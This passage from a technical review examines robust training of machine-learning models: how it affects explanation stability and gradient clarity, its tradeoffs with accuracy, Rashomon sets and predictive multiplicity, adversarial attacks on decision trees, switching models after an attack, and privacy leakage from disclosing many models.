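|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother units, swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The paper calls the third method explicit curvature regularisation, but the formula it gives penalises the squared input gradient. The high learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, which took around four times as long to train. In the last row, the most stable ResNet-50 was guessing at random among ten classes, so a model can score well on this measure without being accurate. Scores also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around the average of 0.61.

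The learning rate is normally a procedural detail, like the starting weights. These results suggest that two teams with the same data, architecture and loss could get explanations that differ greatly in stability because they chose different learning rates. But the standard ResNet-50 was six points less accurate than the one with the high learning rate, so this experiment doesn't compare equally accurate models.

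The benefit did not extend to explanations based on attention. A transformer's attention weights set how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch, and some methods display these weights as an explanation. The usual softmax formula makes the weights add up to 1. An attack can hardly change them if they must stay spread evenly over 100 patches, but if one patch can receive nearly all the weight, an attack can shift that weight to another patch. Higher learning rates permit more concentrated attention and so made these explanations less stable. Replacing softmax with a formula that doesn't force the weights to add up to 1 restored the benefit, although this depended heavily on which activation function was used. All the networks were trained from scratch on small data sets.

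### Whether clearer gradients are more faithful

The input gradients of a standard image classifier usually look like noise, while those of a robust one often trace the object's outline. Researchers call the second kind perceptually aligned gradients. Both kinds are exact at the image itself, because each is the rate at which its own network's output changes with the input, even though the aligned gradients look like better explanations.

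The robust network's gradient stays accurate over a longer distance. If the second derivative is at most K, predicting the output from the gradient gives an error of at most Kr²/2 at a distance r. For r = 0.01, the limit is 0.5 when K = 10,000 and 0.00005 when K = 1. A smooth model will therefore mislead people less often when they use its gradient to judge how it responds to similar inputs.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the visual difference in terms of the data manifold. They call a model off-manifold robust if random changes that leave the manifold affect its output much less than random changes in general. They prove that, for very small changes, this is equivalent to the model's gradient pointing almost entirely along the manifold.

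Robust training doesn't distinguish between directions, so it isn't obvious why it should have this effect. Their argument starts by splitting the gradient penalty:

λ × (gradient along the manifold)² + λ × (gradient off the manifold)².

Reducing the first part raises the classification loss because it makes the classes harder to tell apart. Reducing the second part doesn't affect the loss, since all the training data lie on the manifold.

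The manipulated credit model, in which tax is always 40% of income, illustrates this. Its weights of 4.1 for income and −10 for tax have a squared length of 116.8, of which only 0.0086 lies along the line of real applicants. A very weak gradient penalty selects the smallest weights that give every real applicant the same score as before, which are 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax. The gradient then lies exactly along the line of real applicants. But the original, unmanipulated model had weights of 0.1 and 0, so it ignored tax, whereas the penalised model uses it. The penalty therefore produces a third model, whose tidier explanation would be wrong for the original.

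In experiments on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder and trained networks using several robust training methods. At first, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. Stronger penalties reduced off-manifold sensitivity and left sensitivity along the manifold almost unchanged. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

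They measured how clear the gradients were by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, which estimates how to change an image to make it more typical of the data. The similarity peaked at an intermediate strength of robust training and then declined, so more robustness doesn't always give clearer gradients. Because the measure compares a network's gradient with the structure of the data, it can't show that the gradient explains the network more faithfully.

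In their theory, the gradient of an ideal classifier lies along the "signal", the part of the image that carries information about the class, and excludes the "distractor", such as a background unrelated to the label. They hypothesise, but don't prove, that robust networks approximate this. They also note that some tasks have no distractor to exclude. In ordinary MNIST, for example, the whole digit is signal.

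### What the gradients highlight

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, had already tested whether pixels with large gradients matter more for the task. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient and made two new data sets, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest-ranked. They trained a new network on each. If the ranking is good, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

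Standard networks sometimes failed this test badly, though a simple network trained on house numbers passed. Adversarially trained networks passed fairly consistently across four image data sets.

Because the test trains new networks, it measures how much information the highlighted pixels contain about the class, not whether the original network used them. Suppose a lending model uses income, but an explanation wrongly credits length of employment. If employment predicts default nearly as well, a new model trained on employment alone will be accurate, and the wrong explanation will pass the test.

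Real images have no known correct explanation, so Shah and colleagues built a data set called BlockMNIST. Each image has a digit in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the digit at the top or bottom at random. Standard networks had large gradients in both halves, while robust networks had them only around the digit. They call the standard networks' behaviour feature leakage, because the gradient for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that it occurs in a simplified version of the task for a very wide network with one hidden layer.

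A network that looks for digits in both halves may well respond if someone starts to draw one over the square pattern, and the leaked gradient correctly reflects this sensitivity. It misleads only a viewer who takes it to show where the digit is. Adversarial training changed the explanation by reducing the network's sensitivity.

The two groups therefore largely agree about robust networks. Two years later, Srinivas and colleagues offered a reason for what Shah and colleagues had observed. They also ran a similar check, adding a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. Both the standard and robust networks were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the difference was much greater in the robust network.

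Clarity by itself is poor evidence of faithfulness. Shah and colleagues cite earlier checks in which some methods with attractive maps produced much the same map after researchers randomised the model or its labels. Plain input gradients passed those checks. A clear gradient from a robust network is more credible than a clear map from a method that failed them, because the gradient measures how the network actually responds to changes in its input. But it explains only the robust network, so a company that deploys a standard model can't use the robust network's gradients to justify the standard model's decisions.

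### Features inside the network

Srinivas extends the argument from gradients to the features inside a network. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it is the same for different internal arrangements that produce the same outputs. Researchers who interpret the internal features may therefore be studying one arbitrary arrangement of several. He recommends regularising the internals during training, much as robust training regularises gradients.

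The methods in this section can't do that directly. Adversarial training, input-gradient penalties and curvature penalties depend only on how the output varies with the input, so two networks that compute the same function get the same score on all three objectives, even if their features are very different.

Penalties on weights can sometimes distinguish between such networks. In the earlier pair, a layer in the first network passes on a and b, and the matching layer in the second passes on their sum and difference, here divided by √2. If the next layer outputs a, the squared weights add up to 3 in both networks, so a ridge penalty is the same for both. The absolute weights add up to 3 in the first and 4.24 in the second, so a lasso penalty favours the first, whose features are easier to name.

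Srinivas considers two reasons to think the internals are less arbitrary than this. One is that rectified linear units treat each neuron separately, which may encourage features to line up with individual neurons. The other is the hypothesis that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in their internal space. He accepts both as important observations, but thinks methods that depend on such accidental structure are prone to fail. Rectified linear units do rule out many rearrangements, since mixing their inputs generally changes what a layer computes, but they don't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning.

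Steerling's training losses for named concepts are one attempt at the kind of constraint Srinivas wants. He considers the choice of regulariser an open question and names only smoothness and architectural constraints as candidates.

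## Whether accuracy stays the same

Robust training produces a model in the Rashomon set only if that model is nearly as accurate as the best one. Even then, predictions for particular people can change while average accuracy stays the same. To call robust training a move along the Rashomon curve, we would also need a nested series of hypothesis spaces and the Rashomon ratio of each.

### A conflict that more data cannot remove

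In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. A small version of their example has two equally common classes, labelled 1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label in 90% of cases and has the opposite sign in the other 10%. Each of a hundred weak features averages 0.3 times the label, with independent noise of standard deviation 1.

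Averaging the weak features cuts the noise to 0.1, so the sign of their average is right in 99.9% of cases. But an attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can turn averages of 0.3 into −0.3, and the sign is then wrong in 99.9% of cases. The strong feature keeps its sign under such a shift, so a rule that uses it alone is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

The conflict arises however the features are combined. After the attack, a case whose strong feature matches its label looks exactly like an unaltered case of the other class whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier that gets the unaltered case right therefore misclassifies the altered one. Matching cases are nine times as common as misleading ones, so a classifier with a clean error of δ has an accuracy of at most 9δ under this attack, for δ up to 10%.

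| Clean accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 9% |
| 97% | 27% |
| 95% | 45% |
| 90% | 90% |

With θ at five percentage points, the Rashomon set contains only models with a clean accuracy of at least 94.9%, and none of them can exceed 46% accuracy under attack. The robust rule has a clean accuracy of 90%, so it is outside the set. If the strong feature matched the label in 96% of cases, the rule would be about four points below the best model and would belong to the set. Whether the set includes the robust rule therefore depends on how well the features that an attacker can't reverse predict the label.

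### When the classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the conflict seen in practice may come from limited data or poor training, not from the task itself. Suppose cases from different classes are always more than 2r apart. A rule that gives each input the class of the nearest case is then perfectly accurate. It is also robust to shifts smaller than r, because the shifted input is within r of its own case and more than r from every case of another class. The example with 100 weak features doesn't meet this condition, because the attack can move cases of one class to where the other class lies.

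The nearest-case rule depends on having every possible case. With a limited sample, the same rule can be accurate and robust on the training data but do badly on new cases. An accurate, robust model can therefore exist without any training method finding it. If a network loses ten points of accuracy in adversarial training, the resulting network is outside the Rashomon set, but the set may still contain a robust model.

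For small decision trees, researchers can search the whole set of nearly equally accurate trees. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* does this on tabular data from high-stakes applications, using seven measures of qualities such as robustness, fairness and privacy. The set almost always contained trees that matched or beat the best methods designed for one of these qualities. This is the most direct support for the idea that robustness is available at nearly equal accuracy, but the trees were selected from a complete list, and nobody can make such a list for neural networks.

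### Mild and strong robust training

How much accuracy image networks lose depends on how strongly they are regularised. In the CIFAR-10 results of Woods and colleagues, a five-point tolerance would include the adversarially trained network, which lost 4.8 points, but exclude a strongly penalised one that lost 7.7. A two-point tolerance would exclude both but keep the network with the weakest penalty. These networks date from 2019, so newer ones may lose different amounts.

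Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set depends as much on the reference model as on the tolerance. In the Imagenette experiments of Mehrpanah and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was one point more accurate than the standard one but six points less accurate than the same architecture trained with an input-gradient penalty. A five-point tolerance measured from the penalised network therefore excludes the adversarially trained one. A comparison with an ordinary network shows that robust training stays within the Rashomon set only if the ordinary network is close to the best.

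### The same accuracy, different people

Equally accurate models can make mistakes on different people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures of it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), both of which compare the models in a Rashomon set with a baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction changes when a single model from the set replaces the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model in the set.

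Take ten people, a yes-or-no prediction for each, and three models in the set, with model A as the baseline.

| Model | People it gets wrong | Accuracy | People whose prediction differs from A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 80% | none |
| B | 1, 3 | 80% | 2, 3 |
| C | 4, 5 | 80% | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

Models A, B and C are all 80% accurate. Switching from A to B changes two of the ten predictions, and switching from A to C changes four, so discrepancy is 40%. Five people, numbers 1 to 5, would get a different prediction if B or C replaced A, so ambiguity is 50%.

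High accuracy limits discrepancy because two models can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong. The share of cases they disagree on therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Woods and colleagues' standard network had an error rate of 7.8% and their mildly penalised one 7.6%, so the two may have disagreed on up to 15.4% of the test images. Ambiguity has no such limit. If ten models are each wrong about a different one of the ten people, every model is 90% accurate and discrepancy is 20%, but ambiguity is 100%.

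A lender that adopts a robust model of equal accuracy may reject some applicants whom the old model would have accepted. For the people affected, this can matter more than a one-point change in average accuracy. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* argues that when equally valid models disagree about someone, the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of model as well as on the evidence.

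The changes may also fall mostly on one group. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and an average over all of them can hide a loss at one. Suppose a model is 90% accurate at each of three hospitals of equal size, and its robust replacement is 92%, 92% and 86% accurate. Both average 90%. The federated learning paper defines three kinds of Rashomon set that treat this case differently:

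- The global set uses the average, so it contains both models at any tolerance.
- The *t*-agreement set requires a given share of the hospitals to find the models similar. With a tolerance of two points, the models pass if the required share is two thirds but fail if it is all three.
- An individual set uses one hospital's data, so the third hospital would exclude the replacement.

### Stress tests

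D'Amour and colleagues trained models with different random seeds. Networks with nearly equal test scores differed in accuracy when the camera changed, and clinical risk predictors differed in how much they depended on physicians' behaviour. The team calls this problem underspecification, because a good test score leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. Some of their stress tests changed details that should be irrelevant, such as the time of day in a medical record.

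Adversarial training constrains a network's response to perturbations of length up to r, but not these other properties. A new camera can change an image by far more than r, so a robust network may perform better or worse on its images than a standard network of equal accuracy. Because the seed alone can change the results so much, identifying which differences come from robust training requires comparing several networks of each kind, rather than one of each.

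*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves that the Rashomon set is stable when the distribution of inputs changes slightly and the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If a model is within θ/2 of the best before the change, it is within θ of the best afterwards. But the theorem's condition implies that the probability of any event may change by at most θ/4, which is half a percentage point when θ is two points. A new camera affects nearly every image, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The guarantee is also relative to the new best model, so every model in the set could still become less accurate.

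A related theorem covers edits to the data. If K of the n training cases change, every model in the old set is also in the new one, provided the tolerance rises by 2K/n. Researchers ran experiments on four data sets, with a tolerance of 3 points and edits to as many as 6% of the cases. All the original trees stayed in the set when the tolerance rose by 2K/n. But for a 6% edit, that means raising it from 3 points to 15. At the original tolerance, some trees dropped out, and more did so as the edits grew.

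### Attacks on a single tree

The same paper argues that any one sparse model is easy to attack. It proves this for rule lists, which are chains of if–then rules read from the top. Consider a list for predicting default:

1. If the applicant has no missed payments, predict repayment.
2. Otherwise, if her debts are high, predict default.
3. Otherwise, predict repayment.

Anyone who can alter the record of missed payments can get a future defaulter past the first rule, whatever the other rules are. When each rule tests a single feature, an attacker needs to change only one feature per case. The guaranteed damage grows with the number of positive cases (here, the defaulters). The paper concludes that a data set with balanced classes is unlikely to allow a robust rule list.

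The researchers also tested this on decision trees for COMPAS, credit card default and a credit-risk data set from the company FICO. They built Rashomon sets with a tolerance of 0.01 and attacked each tree separately, changing one feature in each case. Accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for every tree but one.

They had converted all the features to yes-or-no questions, so changing one answer may represent a large difference, such as between no prior offences and several. This is a harsher attack than an imperceptible change to an image, but searching those three Rashomon sets for a tree that withstands it would have been almost useless. A tree that matches the best specialised methods, as those in *The Rashomon Set Has It All* do, may not withstand attack.

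### Switching to another model

The paper's name for replacing an attacked model with another member of the set is reactive robustness. It requires no retraining, and how much it can help depends on how often the two models disagree:

difference in accuracy on the altered cases ≤ share of altered cases on which the models disagree.

Suppose an attack has reduced a tree's accuracy to 10%. A replacement that agrees with the tree on 95% of the altered cases can be at most 15% accurate on those cases. Membership of the Rashomon set limits how much two models can disagree on ordinary cases but not on altered ones, so a good replacement can exist even when θ is small.

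In the salary and deposits regression, the benefit of switching models depends on which model is replaced. The most damaging attack of length r on the model with weights (2, 0) changes only the salary and moves that model's output by 2r. It moves the output of (1, 1) by r and leaves the output of (0, 2) unchanged, so either replacement helps. The most damaging attack on (1, 1) changes salary and deposits by 0.71r each. That moves the output of all three models by 1.41r, so switching does not help.

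This is consistent with the paper's result for linear classifiers, which compares weight vectors of equal length. Among those, an attack does less damage to models whose weights point in a more different direction. The vector (2, 0) is longer than (1, 1), and the extra length cancels the benefit of its different direction.

The researchers attacked the best tree and measured the accuracy of all the other trees on the altered cases. They defined the sets by error plus a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and chose the tolerances to make the sets large.

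| Data set | Tolerance | Average number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.01 | 595,508 |
| Bank marketing | 0.02 | 1,525,531 |
| COMPAS | 0.01 | 846,640 |
| Credit card default | 0.01 | 127,601 |
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 99,962 |
| FICO | 0.01 | 300,473 |

Trees whose predictions on unaltered cases differed more from those of the best tree tended to resist the attack better. The rank correlation was positive on all six data sets and above 0.7 on four. It was lower on Adult and Bank, where some trees made the same predictions as the best tree on unaltered cases and still did well under attack. So even models that agree on every available case can respond very differently to altered ones.

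Switching models works only while the attacker targets the old one. Once the attacker learns about the replacement, the replacement is as vulnerable as any other single tree. An attacker might also target several trees at once, so the researchers built trees on samples of 100 cases and searched for alterations that would fool up to ten of them at once. The trees' accuracy rose as the attack had to fool more of them, because an alteration that fools many different trees is hard to find. The search takes exponential time, so the researchers stopped at ten.

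The researchers also tested ten image classifiers on AwA2, a set of animal photographs. These classifiers first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the animal. They were 97.3% accurate on average with unaltered images. An attack reduced the targeted classifier to 44.0% and the other nine to 61.7%. Switching from the targeted classifier to another would therefore recover only 17.7 of the 53.3 points lost, about a third, although the paper describes the attack as transferring poorly. All ten classifiers share the same pretrained image network, which may explain why the attack also affected the other nine so much.

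Reactive robustness therefore differs from what adversarial training aims for, which is a network that withstands attacks aimed at itself. A diverse Rashomon set instead lets users switch to another model after an attack has succeeded. Switching, like retraining, can also change the explanations.

### What disclosing more models reveals

An organisation may want to publish several good models, perhaps to show a regulator the alternatives, but many different trees together reveal more about the training data than a single sparse tree does. A single sparse tree reveals little. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves that the information such a tree carries about its training data grows at most in proportion to the number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features.

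One way to see this is to average the disclosed models' predictions. Suppose that 30% of a certain kind of applicant default. Among 1,000 models in the set, the average predicted risk for these applicants is 32%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. For a random selection of m models, the paper's limit on the expected gap between their average and the true rate is

√(0.02² + 0.2² × (1000 − m)/(999m)).

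This is 20 points for one model, 6.6 for ten, 2.8 for 100 and 2 for all 1,000. Using all 1,000 still leaves 2 points because the set as a whole is slightly wrong.

The paper distinguishes learning how often a kind of applicant defaults from learning whether a particular person was in the training data. It argues that publishing a whole Rashomon set may reveal little about any one person when the data set is large, because removing one case hardly changes the set.

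The leakage experiments used a stronger attack, a program called DRAFT that tries to reconstruct a random forest's training data. The researchers drew 100 people from each of the six data sets, built a Rashomon set from each sample, and gave DRAFT up to 200 of its trees. Trees that differed more from one another gave more accurate reconstructions than trees that resembled the best one. A selection spread evenly from the most similar trees to the most different leaked more than either. A single sparse tree leaked less than a single dense one, but with enough trees, the sparse ones leaked more. Each person has more influence on the trees in a sample of 100 than in a normal training set, so these experiments probably overstate the risk for large data sets.

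The paper suggests disclosing trees until the reconstruction error has fallen 35% below a baseline or more trees no longer add much robustness, whichever comes first. On COMPAS, the privacy limit allowed only two trees. On Diabetes, it allowed 120, but robustness levelled off after 12. The researchers describe the 35% threshold as illustrative, and an organisation with sensitive data would presumably choose a lower one.

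In small neural networks, the privacy risk usually rose with the number of models disclosed. The paper also cites earlier studies in which adversarial training, a form of robust training, increased privacy risk, so two equally accurate networks may differ in how much they reveal about the people in the training data.

### Whether robust training traces a Rashomon curve

A Lipschitz limit on a model's slope does produce nested hypothesis spaces, because every function whose slope never exceeds 1 also satisfies a limit of 2. The earlier series of linear models with two identical inputs is an example, since a linear model's slope is the length of its weight vector. Caps of 0.25, 1 and 4 on the sum of the squared weights are slope limits of 0.5, 1 and 2. The smallest weights that fit perfectly, (1, 1), have a slope of 1.41, so any limit above that doesn't reduce accuracy, and lower limits move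 the space onto the horizontal bar of the Γ.

Classifiers need an extra condition, because a network can meet any slope limit by shrinking its scores, just as it can meet a cap on its weights, without changing a single classification. One remedy is to count a case as correct only if the right class leads by at least 1. If the lead can change by at most K per unit of distance, then

safe distance around a correct case ≥ 1/K.

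With K = 10, no perturbation shorter than 0.1 can change the class of a correctly classified case, and with K = 2, none shorter than 0.5 can. Lowering K in steps would then give a series of smaller spaces whose correct predictions are more robust, and one could draw a Rashomon curve for that series.

The usual methods of robust training don't impose such a limit. Adversarial training and input-gradient penalties act at or near the training cases, and the slope elsewhere can be as large as the architecture allows. Each run also produces only one network, so plotting the accuracy of ten networks trained at ten strengths shows how robustness trades off against accuracy, but not how many accurate models exist at each strength, which the vertical axis of a Rashomon curve measures.

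Replacing ordinary risk with worst-case risk can also change the ratio while the hypothesis space stays the same, so a change in the ratio after switching to a robust objective is not evidence of a smaller hypothesis space. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) computes the ratio for linear boundaries between two bell-shaped clouds of points. In a simple case of this kind, the centres of the clouds are three standard deviations apart, and the boundaries all pass through the midpoint between them, with every direction equally likely. The best boundary has an error of 6.7%, and with two features and θ at five percentage points, the ratio is 21%. If an attacker can move every case by 0.5 standard deviations, the same boundary is still the best, but its error rises to 15.9% and the ratio falls to 16%. With three features, the ratio falls from 10% to 6%.

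The same work derives a lower bound on the ratio for a randomly initialised network with two layers. This result is the closest match to the networks in robustness experiments, but it doesn't provide a series of measured ratios. Estimating the ratios by drawing networks at random would be very difficult, because so few random networks are accurate. Nobody seems to have measured Rashomon ratios for robustly trained networks yet, so the claim that robust training traces a Rashomon curve is an untested analogy.
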